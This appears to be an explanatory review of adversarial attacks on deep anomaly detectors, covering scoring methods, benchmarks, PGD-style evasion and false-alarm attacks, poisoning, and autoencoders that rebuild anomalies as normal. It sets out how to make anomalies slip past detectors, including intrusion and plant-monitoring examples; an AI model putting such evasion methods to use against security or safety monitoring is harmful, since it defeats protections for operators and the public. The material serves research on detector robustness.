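# Adversarial robustness of deep anomaly detectors: evasion, false alarms and the limits of classifier defences

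## What is a deep anomaly detector, and what is an adversarial attack?

An anomaly detector is a model that flags data that departs from what is normal for some process, such as a scratched part on a production line, a fraudulent card payment or a diseased region in a retinal scan. A deep anomaly detector does this with a neural network, usually trained on normal data alone. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training data that makes the model give a wrong output. Much of the research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection*, Yuan and Wu (2022) complained that researchers had put far too little effort into making anomaly detectors trustworthy, compared with classifiers.

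### Scores, thresholds and errors

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In the review's probabilistic version of this definition, normal data follow some distribution with density p⁺, and an anomaly is a point x where p⁺(x) is very low. Nobody can write down p⁺ for data such as photographs of hazelnuts, so a detector has to estimate from examples, directly or indirectly, where the normal data lie.

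The result is an anomaly score s(x), a number that rises as x looks less normal. A model that estimates a density p(x) can use −log p(x). Many deep detectors skip the density and use a distance or a prediction error instead. A threshold τ then turns the score into a decision:

$$\text{alarm if } s(x) \ge \tau$$

The rule misses any anomaly that scores below τ and gives a false alarm for any normal input that scores at or above τ. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. A hospital or a bank's fraud team may prefer a low threshold because a miss can do serious harm. An operator watching a fast stream of sensor data may need a higher one, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many alarms when there are a million readings a day.

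Choosing τ is awkward because the developer often has no real anomalies to test it on. A common approach is to set it using only the scores of normal training data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) puts τ at the 95th percentile of those scores, so about one normal input in twenty triggers an alarm if new data resemble the training data. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses the mean training score plus five standard deviations, which is far more permissive. These rules are largely conventions, and choosing a good threshold remains difficult. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021) compared several techniques for doing so in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* and concluded that the task is very hard in practice.

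### Why the training data is usually normal

Training an ordinary two-class classifier requires both normal and anomalous examples, and anomalies can be hard to collect. Bergmann and colleagues note that factories tune their processes to produce as few defects as possible, so there are plenty of images of good parts and very few of bad ones. It is also often unclear beforehand which defects will occur. Ruff and colleagues raise a more basic problem in their review. Anything that isn't normal counts as an anomaly, so a few labelled anomalies rarely represent the whole category. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise scratches may well fail to detect a missing screw.

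In most applications, a "normal-only" training set is unlabelled, and practitioners assume that nearly all of it is normal. The review models such a set as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contamination rate. As η grows, the detector learns to treat some of the anomalies as normal. Contamination happens by accident, for instance when a machine has already begun to wear out while engineers are recording its "healthy" behaviour.

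Some developers train the detector with a large auxiliary dataset, such as stock photographs, that stands in for the anomalies they lack. This method is called outlier exposure.

### Four ways to compute a score

**Reconstruction.** An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which compresses the input into a shorter code, and a decoder d, which tries to rebuild the input from that code. Training minimises the difference between the two on normal data. The same difference, the reconstruction error, then serves as the score:

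$$s(x) = \lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2$$

The network has learned regularities that normal inputs share, so it should rebuild an anomaly badly, but training never penalises it for rebuilding one well. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) say the difficulty lies in choosing how much to compress. An autoencoder with no compression can simply copy its input, while one that compresses to a single value can at best return an average.

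**One-class models.** The same 2018 paper introduced Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) as an alternative that trains directly for anomaly detection. A network φ turns each input into a feature vector, and training pulls the vectors of normal examples towards a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

$$s(x) = \lVert \varphi(x; W^*) - c \rVert^2$$

where W* stands for the trained weights. There is an obvious way to cheat at this objective. A network that outputs c for every input has zero distance on the training data and detects nothing. To rule out this "hypersphere collapse", the designers fix c before training, strip the constant (bias) terms from the network's layers and avoid activation functions that can saturate at a non-zero value.

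**Nearest neighbour over stored features.** PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, needs no training on the product it inspects. It takes a network that already classifies everyday photographs, runs the normal images through it, and stores the intermediate features of every small patch in a memory bank M. For a new image x with patch features P(x), the method finds each patch's distance to its nearest stored feature and keeps the largest:

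$$s(x) = \max_{p \in P(x)} \; \min_{m \in M} \; \lVert p - m \rVert_2$$

*Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the score in this form. One strange patch is enough to set off an alarm, so the score can catch small defects such as a scratch on a metal nut. The full method also raises the score somewhat when the nearest stored feature is rare among the normal ones. Storing every patch would be slow and take a lot of memory, so Roth and colleagues keep a small subset that covers the same region of feature space. A bank with 1% of the original features performed almost as well as the full bank.

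**Forecasting.** For time series, such as readings from the sensors of a water plant, a model can predict the next values from the recent past and score the size of its mistake. With D sensors and a forecast of H steps made at time t,

$$s_t = \frac{1}{HD}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\hat{x}_{t+h,d} - x_{t+h,d}\right)^2$$

where x̂ is the forecast and x is what the sensors then recorded. *Real-Time Proactive Anomaly Detection via Forward and Backward Forecast Modeling* (2026) uses this mean squared error as one of its two scoring strategies. Forecasting isn't the default for time series, however. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) found reconstruction to be the most common basis for the score, along with hybrids that add a reconstruction error to a prediction error.

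Developers combine the families for image data too. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026) scores retinal scans by both reconstruction error and distance to the nearest normal feature, because the simple component that rebuilds the image may lose signs of disease that the encoder has picked up. Whatever the family, an attacker with access to the model can usually differentiate the score with respect to the input, and attacks on neural networks rely on this.

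### How researchers test detectors

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when anomalies are rare. If one part in a thousand is defective, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of anomalies a detector catches against the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags, as τ sweeps over all its possible values. The area under it has a convenient meaning:

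$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left[\,s(x_{\text{anomalous}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\,\right]$$

for an anomaly and a normal input drawn at random, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; many papers print it as a percentage.

Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. But an operator has to use a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show how many errors a detector makes there. It can also hide a lot about how a detector performs under attack. Even without an attacker, a detector with a very high AUROC can make mistakes. A version of PatchCore with an AUROC of 99.1% misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images, even though Roth and colleagues had picked the threshold that gave the best result on those same images.

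Those images come from MVTec AD, the standard benchmark for industrial inspection. MVTec, a German maker of machine-vision software, released it in 2019. It contains 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object, including screws, pills and toothbrushes, and five textures, such as leather and wood. The 3,629 training images show no defects. The test set has 467 images of good items and 1,258 of defective ones, covering 73 types of defect. Researchers train a separate detector for each category on a small training set, from 60 images for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts. They then average the scores over the fifteen categories, as *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) does.

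The benchmark has become too easy to separate the best methods. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) noted in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that leading detectors often differ by less than a percentage point in how well they outline defects. Their replacement has eight harder scenarios, including transparent objects, overlapping parts and changes of lighting. The leading methods averaged below 60% on it in AU-PRO, a measure of how well a detector outlines defects. A near-perfect score on the older set is therefore weak evidence that industrial inspection is solved, even without adversarial attacks.

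Researchers can more easily reuse a dataset built for classification, such as CIFAR-10, which holds small photographs in ten classes, from airplanes to trucks. Under the one-class protocol, they declare one class normal, train only on that class, and treat the other nine as anomalies at test time, repeating this for each class. In the 2018 experiments with Deep SVDD, CIFAR-10 gave 5,000 training images per run. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the simpler of the two Deep SVDD variants reached an average AUROC between 88.5% and 99.7%, depending on which digit was normal. On CIFAR-10 it scored much lower, with 75.9% when ships were the normal class and 50.8% when birds were. The bird score is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, which leaves little detection ability for an attack to remove.

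Bergmann and colleagues also objected that success on relabelled classes may not carry over to subtle defects, because a truck differs from a training set of cats far more than a surface with a hairline crack differs from an intact one.

### A neighbouring task: out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is so similar to anomaly detection that some writers use the terms interchangeably, and Roth and colleagues describe industrial inspection as an OOD problem. Ruff and colleagues distinguish the two in their review. In OOD detection, the goal is to train a classifier and also flag inputs that belong to none of its classes. A road-sign classifier, for example, should flag an advertisement. The class labels carry information about the structure of the normal data, which helps detection. A detector trained on pictures of good screws has no such labels, so a result about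 the robustness of OOD detectors doesn't automatically hold for anomaly detectors, even when both use the same scoring formula.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon after a change too faint to notice. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). No value in the image changes by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

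That limit is the perturbation budget ε. If δ is the change to the input, the most common constraint is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than ε. Being able to change every pixel explains much of the damage. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each change stays tiny. Random noise of the same size has less effect because its contributions to the sum tend to cancel out.

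Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) with respect to the input, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, compared with about 1% of unaltered images for networks of that kind.

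Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger attack that most later work uses. It takes many small steps of size α in place of a single large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The projection Π brings the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their argument was empirical, and they conceded that isolated perturbations with much higher losses might exist.

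The same paper set out the defence that has lasted best, adversarial training, as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst perturbation within the budget, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, training alternates between using PGD to perturb a batch of examples and updating the network on the perturbed versions. A low enough worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so accuracy under PGD is an optimistic estimate of accuracy under the worst attack.

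Adversarial training makes classifiers considerably more robust, but it lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes what became the standard test, CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, which researchers now run with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack showed that many earlier defences were weaker than their inventors had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 classifiers on this test. The most robust one classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images, about six points below the 99.5% that the best ordinary classifier reaches on unaltered images.

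The damage an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, so PGD applies directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and has to learn from the model's outputs, or craft the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Perturbations often do transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against one network, and a second, undefended network misclassified 40.9% of them. Black-box attacks are still usually weaker. The CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell to 46% under white-box attack kept 64% under transferred attacks.

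Anomaly detectors have been used to protect classifiers from adversarial attacks. In the 2018 paper on Deep SVDD, Ruff and colleagues trained the detector on 780 pictures of stop signs and tested whether it could distinguish 20 adversarial stop signs from 270 ordinary ones. The better variant reached an AUROC of 80.3%. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) train detectors to help protect a network that makes decisions about patients. In this kind of work, the adversarial perturbation is the anomaly to detect. When the anomaly detector is the target, the defect or intrusion is already present, and the attacker perturbs the input to make the detector's score wrong.

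## How does attacking a detector differ from attacking a classifier?

PGD attacks a classifier by raising its classification loss. An anomaly detector predicts no class, so the attacker works on the anomaly score instead, pushing it up for normal inputs and down for anomalies. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, write the adapted attack as

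$$x^{t+1} = x^t + y\cdot\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x s(x^t)\right)$$

x^t is the input after t steps, starting from the unaltered input x⁰, and s is the anomaly score. The gradient ∇ₓs is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel or sensor reading. The sign function and the step size α work as in ordinary PGD. The label y is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly, so the formula raises the score of a normal input and lowers the score of an anomaly. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) also includes PGD's projection onto the perturbation budget ε.

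The formula needs a usable gradient, which nearest-neighbour detectors such as PatchCore don't readily supply. Their score depends on which stored feature is closest, and a small perturbation can change which feature that is. Khan and Krawczyk therefore train a small network to predict each patch's distance to its nearest stored feature, and run PGD on that prediction. On MVTec AD with ε = 8/255, twenty steps were enough to make normal images tend to score higher than defective ones.

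### One score, two directions

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a score is at least τ = 1.0, a normal input scores 0.9 and an anomaly scores 1.2. An attacker must raise the normal input's score by 0.1 to cause a false alarm, or lower the anomaly's score by slightly more than 0.2 to evade detection.

The perturbation needed depends on how steep the score is. If every pixel moves by the budget ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by roughly ε‖∇s‖₁, where ‖∇s‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If that sum is 10 at both inputs, a budget of 0.01 triggers the false alarm and a budget just over 0.02 hides the anomaly. The usual image budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is enough for both.

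Moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. At τ = 1.1, an attacker must raise the normal input's score by 0.2 to cause a false alarm, but only has to lower the anomaly's score by just over 0.1 to evade detection. The two distances always add up to 0.3, the gap between the two scores. To make both attacks harder, a defender has to widen that gap or make the score less steep.

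Early robustness tests often covered only one direction of attack. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, used a version of the signed attack on autoencoders and pointed out that one earlier attack had perturbed only normal data and another only anomalies. Perturbing both is a harsher test, at least when measured by AUROC. If the attacker can shift each score in the example by 0.16, the normal input rises to 1.06 and the anomaly falls to 1.04. The normal input now scores higher than the anomaly, which lowers AUROC even though the anomaly still raises an alarm.

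Testing the two attacks separately can show that a detector resists one better than the other. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) tested both on synthetic data, with 4,000 normal samples and 1,000 anomalies. Attacks on the anomalies left its detector's AUROC at 1.0 at every perturbation strength. For attacks on the normal samples, the paper reports only "a notable degree of robustness". The data came from mixtures of Gaussian distributions, so the perfect score may not carry over to photographs or network traffic.

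When a detector also has to show where a defect is, an attack can push scores in both directions within a single image. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) labels each pixel +1 if it is normal and −1 if it is defective. The attack then raises the scores of the normal area and lowers those of the defect at the same time, so the detector's map may mark the wrong part of the object as defective.

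### What the defender is missing

A classifier's training data includes examples of every class, and adversarial training perturbs all of them. When a detector has only normal training data, the label y is always +1, as Lo and colleagues note, so adversarial training perturbs only normal examples. This prepares the detector for induced false alarms but not for evasion. Nafez and colleagues call the absence of anomalies from training the primary obstacle to making detectors robust. Mirzaei and colleagues see the lack of labels as a further difficulty. Researchers designed adversarial training for labelled data with several classes, and a set of unlabelled normal images has no second class to separate from the first.

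A classifier must preserve the information that separates its classes, but a detector needs only the information that describes normal data. Lo and colleagues argue that this helps the defender, who can distort a detector's internal features much more heavily than a classifier's. In their example, an autoencoder trained on the digit 8 reconstructs every input as an 8, attacked or not. An adversarial 3 therefore produces a large reconstruction error, which reveals it as an anomaly.

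Collecting some real anomalies helps, but nobody can collect every kind. In their review, Ruff and colleagues set out the standard assumption that most normal data occupy a bounded region, while anomalies may lie anywhere outside it. An attacker can therefore choose the anomaly as well as the perturbation. An intruder with five ways into a network can try all five against a copy of the detector and use the one that scores closest to the threshold before any perturbation. Ruff and colleagues also warn that the compression in deep networks can create "blind spots" in the input space. MVTec AD's test set has 73 types of defect, but it may still miss a blind spot that matters for a type it doesn't include.

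A detector's threshold depends partly on how many alarms the staff can handle, whereas an image classifier usually just picks the class with the highest output. Ruff and colleagues describe the ideal detector as one that accepts the smallest region containing normal data with probability at least 1 − α, and raises an alarm everywhere else. If a system takes a million readings a day, α = 0.001 means about a thousand false alarms. A team that can check only a hundred has to reduce α to 0.0001, which enlarges the accepted region. Any anomaly in the added part now passes without a perturbation, and anomalies just outside it need a smaller one than before.

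Many detectors also keep learning after deployment because normal behaviour changes, as network traffic does with the time of day. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, observe that such detectors need regular retraining and that the new data enter it "without any verification". An attacker who can send new data but can't alter stored data may still be able to shift what the detector accepts as normal. People who label a classifier's training data by hand may notice a problem, but a detector trained on unlabelled data has no such check.

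The training data may also be easy to obtain. Kloft and Laskov point out that anyone who can eavesdrop on an application's traffic can collect roughly the same harmless data that its detector was trained on. They therefore assume that the attacker knows the trained model exactly. This seems reasonable for network traffic, but less so for a camera inside a factory.

### When an altered anomaly is no longer an anomaly

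Research on image classifiers usually assumes that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. If no pixel in a photograph of a cat changes by more than 8/255, the photograph still shows a cat, and a classifier that outputs "dog" is wrong. An attacker who perturbs an anomaly, however, can also lower its anomaly score by making the input normal, in which case the detector is correct not to raise an alarm.

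*A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a water supply with valves that range from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). An attacker closes the valves to cut off a district, then alters the settings to get past the detector. If the alteration pushes the valves to 1, the detector raises no alarm and a standard robustness test would record a successful evasion, even though the water is flowing again.

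Their method checks each apparent evasion with additional "support models". They used a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and trained them only to separate normal from abnormal samples. If both classify the altered sample as normal, the method discards it.

One experiment attacked two neural networks, one convolutional and one recurrent (an LSTM), on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables. The attack changed each variable by 0.005 standard deviations per step, for up to 100 steps, and stopped once the network classified the sample as normal. Of 4 million anomalous samples, about 3.0 million got past the convolutional network and 2.7 million past the LSTM. The support models rejected about 15% and 10% of these, respectively.

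This affected the robustness estimates more than those percentages might suggest. Perales Gómez and colleagues measured robustness as the size of the successful perturbation relative to the original sample. Without the rejected samples, the median was 1.11 for the convolutional network and 0.60 for the LSTM. Including them made both networks look about twice as robust. On standardised data like theirs, replacing a sample with the training average would count as a perturbation of 1.0. Even the corrected median of 1.11 therefore suggests that the attack wasn't finding the smallest change that works, in which case a better attack would make the network look weaker.

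There are two other reasons to treat the numbers as rough. The networks were classifiers trained on labelled faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises with detectors trained only on normal data. The support models were also less accurate than the networks they were checking, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms) of 0.84 and 0.78, compared with 0.98 and 0.93. A perturbation that fools a network may also fool the support models, and the method would then discard a genuine evasion. Perales Gómez and colleagues acknowledge this and name the choice of support models as the method's main limitation.

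It also matters whether the attacker changes the process or only the record of it. In the valve example, the altered value is the actual position of the valve. If the attacker instead falsifies the reading while the valve stays shut, the data can look perfectly normal while the district still has no water. In a factory, an attacker who controls the camera's output and has a budget of 8/255 can likewise erase any stain that differs from its surroundings by no more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The picture then shows a good part, so no detector could find the stain from it. The inspection has failed, but we learn little from this failure about how fragile the detector is.

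If an anomaly is anything that isn't normal, then a normal input with an artificial perturbation is arguably anomalous, and an alarm on it isn't clearly false. Researchers mostly avoid this issue by keeping the perturbation bound ε small and giving the perturbed input the same label as the original.

### A taxonomy of attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classify attacks by when they act and what kind of error they cause. Causative attacks influence the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and exploit the finished model. Integrity attacks let harmful inputs through, and availability attacks make the system reject harmless ones. The attacks on detectors fit into this scheme as follows:

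| | Integrity: anomalies pass | Availability: normal inputs raise alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory (test time)** | Evasion | Induced false alarms |
| **Causative (training time)** | Poisoning that makes anomalies look normal | Poisoning that makes normal inputs look anomalous |

Any of these can be targeted at a particular input or aimed indiscriminately at a broad class of inputs, which gives eight types in all. The distinction affects an attacker's chances, because a spammer who must deliver one specific message has a harder job than one who will settle for any message that gets through.

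Barreno and colleagues describe how attackers evaded a detector that monitored short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The attackers rewrote exploits of two programs, passwd and traceroute, to achieve the same ends with different calls. The rewritten exploits still worked, and they evaded the detector because every sequence short enough for it to examine also occurred in normal use.

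One example of poisoning to cause false alarms involves Autograph, a system that learned to block computer worms. The attacker first scanned the network so that Autograph would treat the attacking machine as infected. The machine then sent packets resembling legitimate requests, and Autograph learned to block the legitimate requests.

Barreno and colleagues found few test-time availability attacks on the learning components of systems. They suspected that an attacker who wants to disrupt a service but can't influence training usually has easier ways to do it.

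The taxonomy covers binary classifiers used in security, not just anomaly detectors, and its main example is a spam filter. Like an anomaly detector, a spam filter faces two opposite attacks, and its operator has to balance missed spam against lost mail. It may also retrain on messages from strangers. These features distinguish a detector from a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, but not from every classifier.

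### The case that detection is classification

A stronger argument against treating detectors as a separate problem is that one standard form of anomaly detection is equivalent to binary classification, as Steinwart, Hush and Scovel proved in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). They had made the same claim in an earlier paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004).

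Let Q be the distribution of the normal data and μ a reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. The density h(x) measures how concentrated Q is at x compared with μ. An input x counts as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a chosen threshold.

Now construct a classification problem. With probability s, draw an example from Q and label it +1. Otherwise draw one from μ and label it −1. (This s is a proportion, not the anomaly score.) The probability that an example at x has the label +1 is

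$$P(y=1\mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

This probability exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. Setting s = 1/(1 + ρ) makes the right-hand side equal to ρ, so the best possible classifier accepts exactly the inputs defined as normal. For example, if ρ = 0.25, then s = 0.8, or four normal examples for every artificial one. An input with h(x) = 0.25 then has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being labelled normal, and one with h(x) = 2 has a probability of about 0.89.

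Steinwart and colleagues also proved that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error rate if and only if the regions they accept approach the true normal region. A developer can therefore generate artificial anomalies from μ and train an ordinary classifier on them. In a test on 16 months of one computer's network traffic, a support vector machine trained this way did much better than the usual one-class version at nearly every value of ρ. Steinwart and colleagues cautioned that the comparison may have penalised the one-class version, which doesn't use a reference distribution.

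The equivalence extends to the attack, since the signed attack is PGD against a two-class classifier. Suppose the classifier's output f(x) is positive for normal inputs and negative for anomalies, and use −f(x) as the anomaly score. For any common loss that falls as y·f(x) rises, a PGD step that increases the loss is then identical to a step of the signed formula.

On this view, a detector differs from a classifier only in its data. The developer lacks examples of one class, and that class is very broad. Setting the threshold means choosing ρ, which a classifier's developer would do by weighting the classes. If good enough stand-ins for the anomalies exist, everything known about defending classifiers should apply. Researchers have continued to build on this idea. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) uses the equivalence for neural networks that detect intrusions. *Bridging Unsupervised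 and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) mixes uniformly distributed artificial anomalies with known real ones, and recovers ordinary unsupervised detection as a special case. Mirzaei and colleagues and Nafez and colleagues distort normal images to produce the missing class, then apply adversarial training.

The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on μ. Steinwart and colleagues say that their justification for artificial anomalies holds only if the samples come from μ and the classifier weights them correctly. They also describe a "model error" that arises when real anomalies follow a different distribution. A detector can then perform almost perfectly on the problem its developer set and still do badly on actual intrusions.

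For images, uniform noise is a particularly poor stand-in for real anomalies. A picture with random pixel values is static, and a classifier can tell hazelnuts from static without learning anything about cracks. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) says that estimating the normal region directly is "obviously" better than training a classifier against uniform noise, but its experiments suggest that this doesn't hold for deep image detectors when the artificial anomalies are natural images.

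Ruff and colleagues accept that detection becomes binary classification when the labelled anomalies represent the real ones, which is rarely the case. An attacker makes the labelled anomalies even less representative. The equivalence theorem concerns average error over Q and μ, and a classifier can have a very low average error while failing on a small set of inputs. The signed attack searches for those inputs, which random anomalies will seldom hit.

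## How can an anomaly be made to look normal?

Evasion is possible because a detector can give low anomaly scores to inputs that are far from normal. Training on normal data does little to prevent this, because it never penalises a low score for an anomaly. Some anomalies therefore score low without any modification, and others need only a small change.

### Anomalies that a detector rebuilds perfectly

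The simplest reconstruction method, principal component analysis (PCA), shows the problem exactly. PCA finds the few directions along which normal data vary most, and rebuilds an input from its components along those directions alone. If the columns of a matrix V hold the directions and the data are centred on zero, the anomaly score of an input x, written as a row of numbers, is

$$s(x) = \lVert x - xVV^{\top} \rVert^2$$

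Now take any combination of the principal directions, a = cVᵀ. The directions are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and

$$aVV^{\top} = cV^{\top}VV^{\top} = cV^{\top} = a$$

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a PCA detector perfectly reconstructs some points arbitrarily far from all its training data, and so gives them a score of zero.

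Suppose a pipe has a meter at each end, and in normal operation both show the same flow, between 1 and 3 litres per second. PCA with one component learns the line on which the two readings are equal. A small leak, with 3 litres per second going in and 2 coming out, scores 0.5. A flow of 50 litres per second at both ends scores zero, although nothing like it has ever happened. Readings of 50 and 49 also score 0.5, so an attacker can hide them with the same small correction that would hide the leak.

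*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) describes the standard PCA procedure for monitoring plants, which was established by the early 1990s. The procedure tracks both the reconstruction error and how far an input has moved within the principal subspace. The second check would catch the 50 litres, but a deep detector that relies on reconstruction error alone lacks it.

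A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum learns the same subspace as PCA, so the proof covers it too. For nonlinear networks, Bouman and Heskes rely mostly on experiments. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units often stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. In tests on two-dimensional data, Bouman and Heskes found regions of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the training data. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the region occupied by normal data. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, extrapolated less but left an area of low error between two clusters of normal points.

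Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to two numbers. They then looked for two-number codes with a low reconstruction error and decoded one into an image. The result shared some features with the training digits but didn't resemble any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Any threshold high enough to accept even one training image would also accept this anomaly.

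Bouman and Heskes had an easier task than evasion, because they could accept any image that scored low. An attacker usually needs a particular anomaly, such as a cracked part, to score low. The low-error regions depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. A developer who has only normal data can't easily tell whether a finished network has such a region. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before relying on the detector, using PGD when the code is too large to search exhaustively.

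Researchers have also found ordinary images that autoencoders rebuild too well. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and found that it could also reproduce all-black images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets. Another autoencoder, trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.006 against plain grey images, which means it scored almost every grey image as more normal than almost every photograph. The same network separated random noise from photographs perfectly, so a developer who tested it only on noise would have missed the problem.

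An anomaly that recombines familiar features can also get a low score. When Yoon and colleagues trained on nine digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly, the AUROC was 0.131 for the digit 1 and 0.537 for the digit 9. They suggest that the network assembles the missing digit from pieces of the others, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), even an autoencoder trained only on zeros reconstructed some other digits better than at least 48% of the normal test images.

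A common explanation is the "identity shortcut", in which the network learns to copy its input instead of learning what normal data have in common (*BoRAD*, 2026). *GT-PSSM* (2026) notes that the problem also affects time-series detectors, where a closer fit to the training data can make detection worse, although its own model didn't show this effect. But copying isn't the whole explanation, or compressing the input more would solve the problem. The network that Bouman and Heskes trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 wasn't simply copying, since its code had only two numbers, and neither was the digit autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues, which failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt.

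Yoon and colleagues proposed a normalised autoencoder as a remedy. During training, it generates inputs that the network currently rebuilds well and raises their reconstruction error, while lowering the error on real training data. This increased the AUROC from 0.006 to 0.963 on grey images and from 0.131 to 0.919 on the digit 1. Those tests used fixed sets of anomalies, so they don't measure how well the method would work against an attacker who searches for anomalies the network still rebuilds well. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) lists other remedies, including rebuilding inputs from a memory of normal prototypes and hiding part of the input from the network. However, both Yoon and colleagues and Bouman and Heskes note that using a memory can make normal data harder to rebuild.

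### Blind directions

A harmful change can look normal without a perfect reconstruction if it barely affects the anomaly score. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when a detector checks several data sources against each other.

Suppose a factory uses sensor readings to predict whether a cooler is working, and a detector checks that the readings are consistent. An attacker who controls some of the sensors wants the prediction to be "healthy" while the cooler is failing. The false readings cause the harm and are themselves the anomaly, whereas many evasion attacks disguise an anomaly that already exists.

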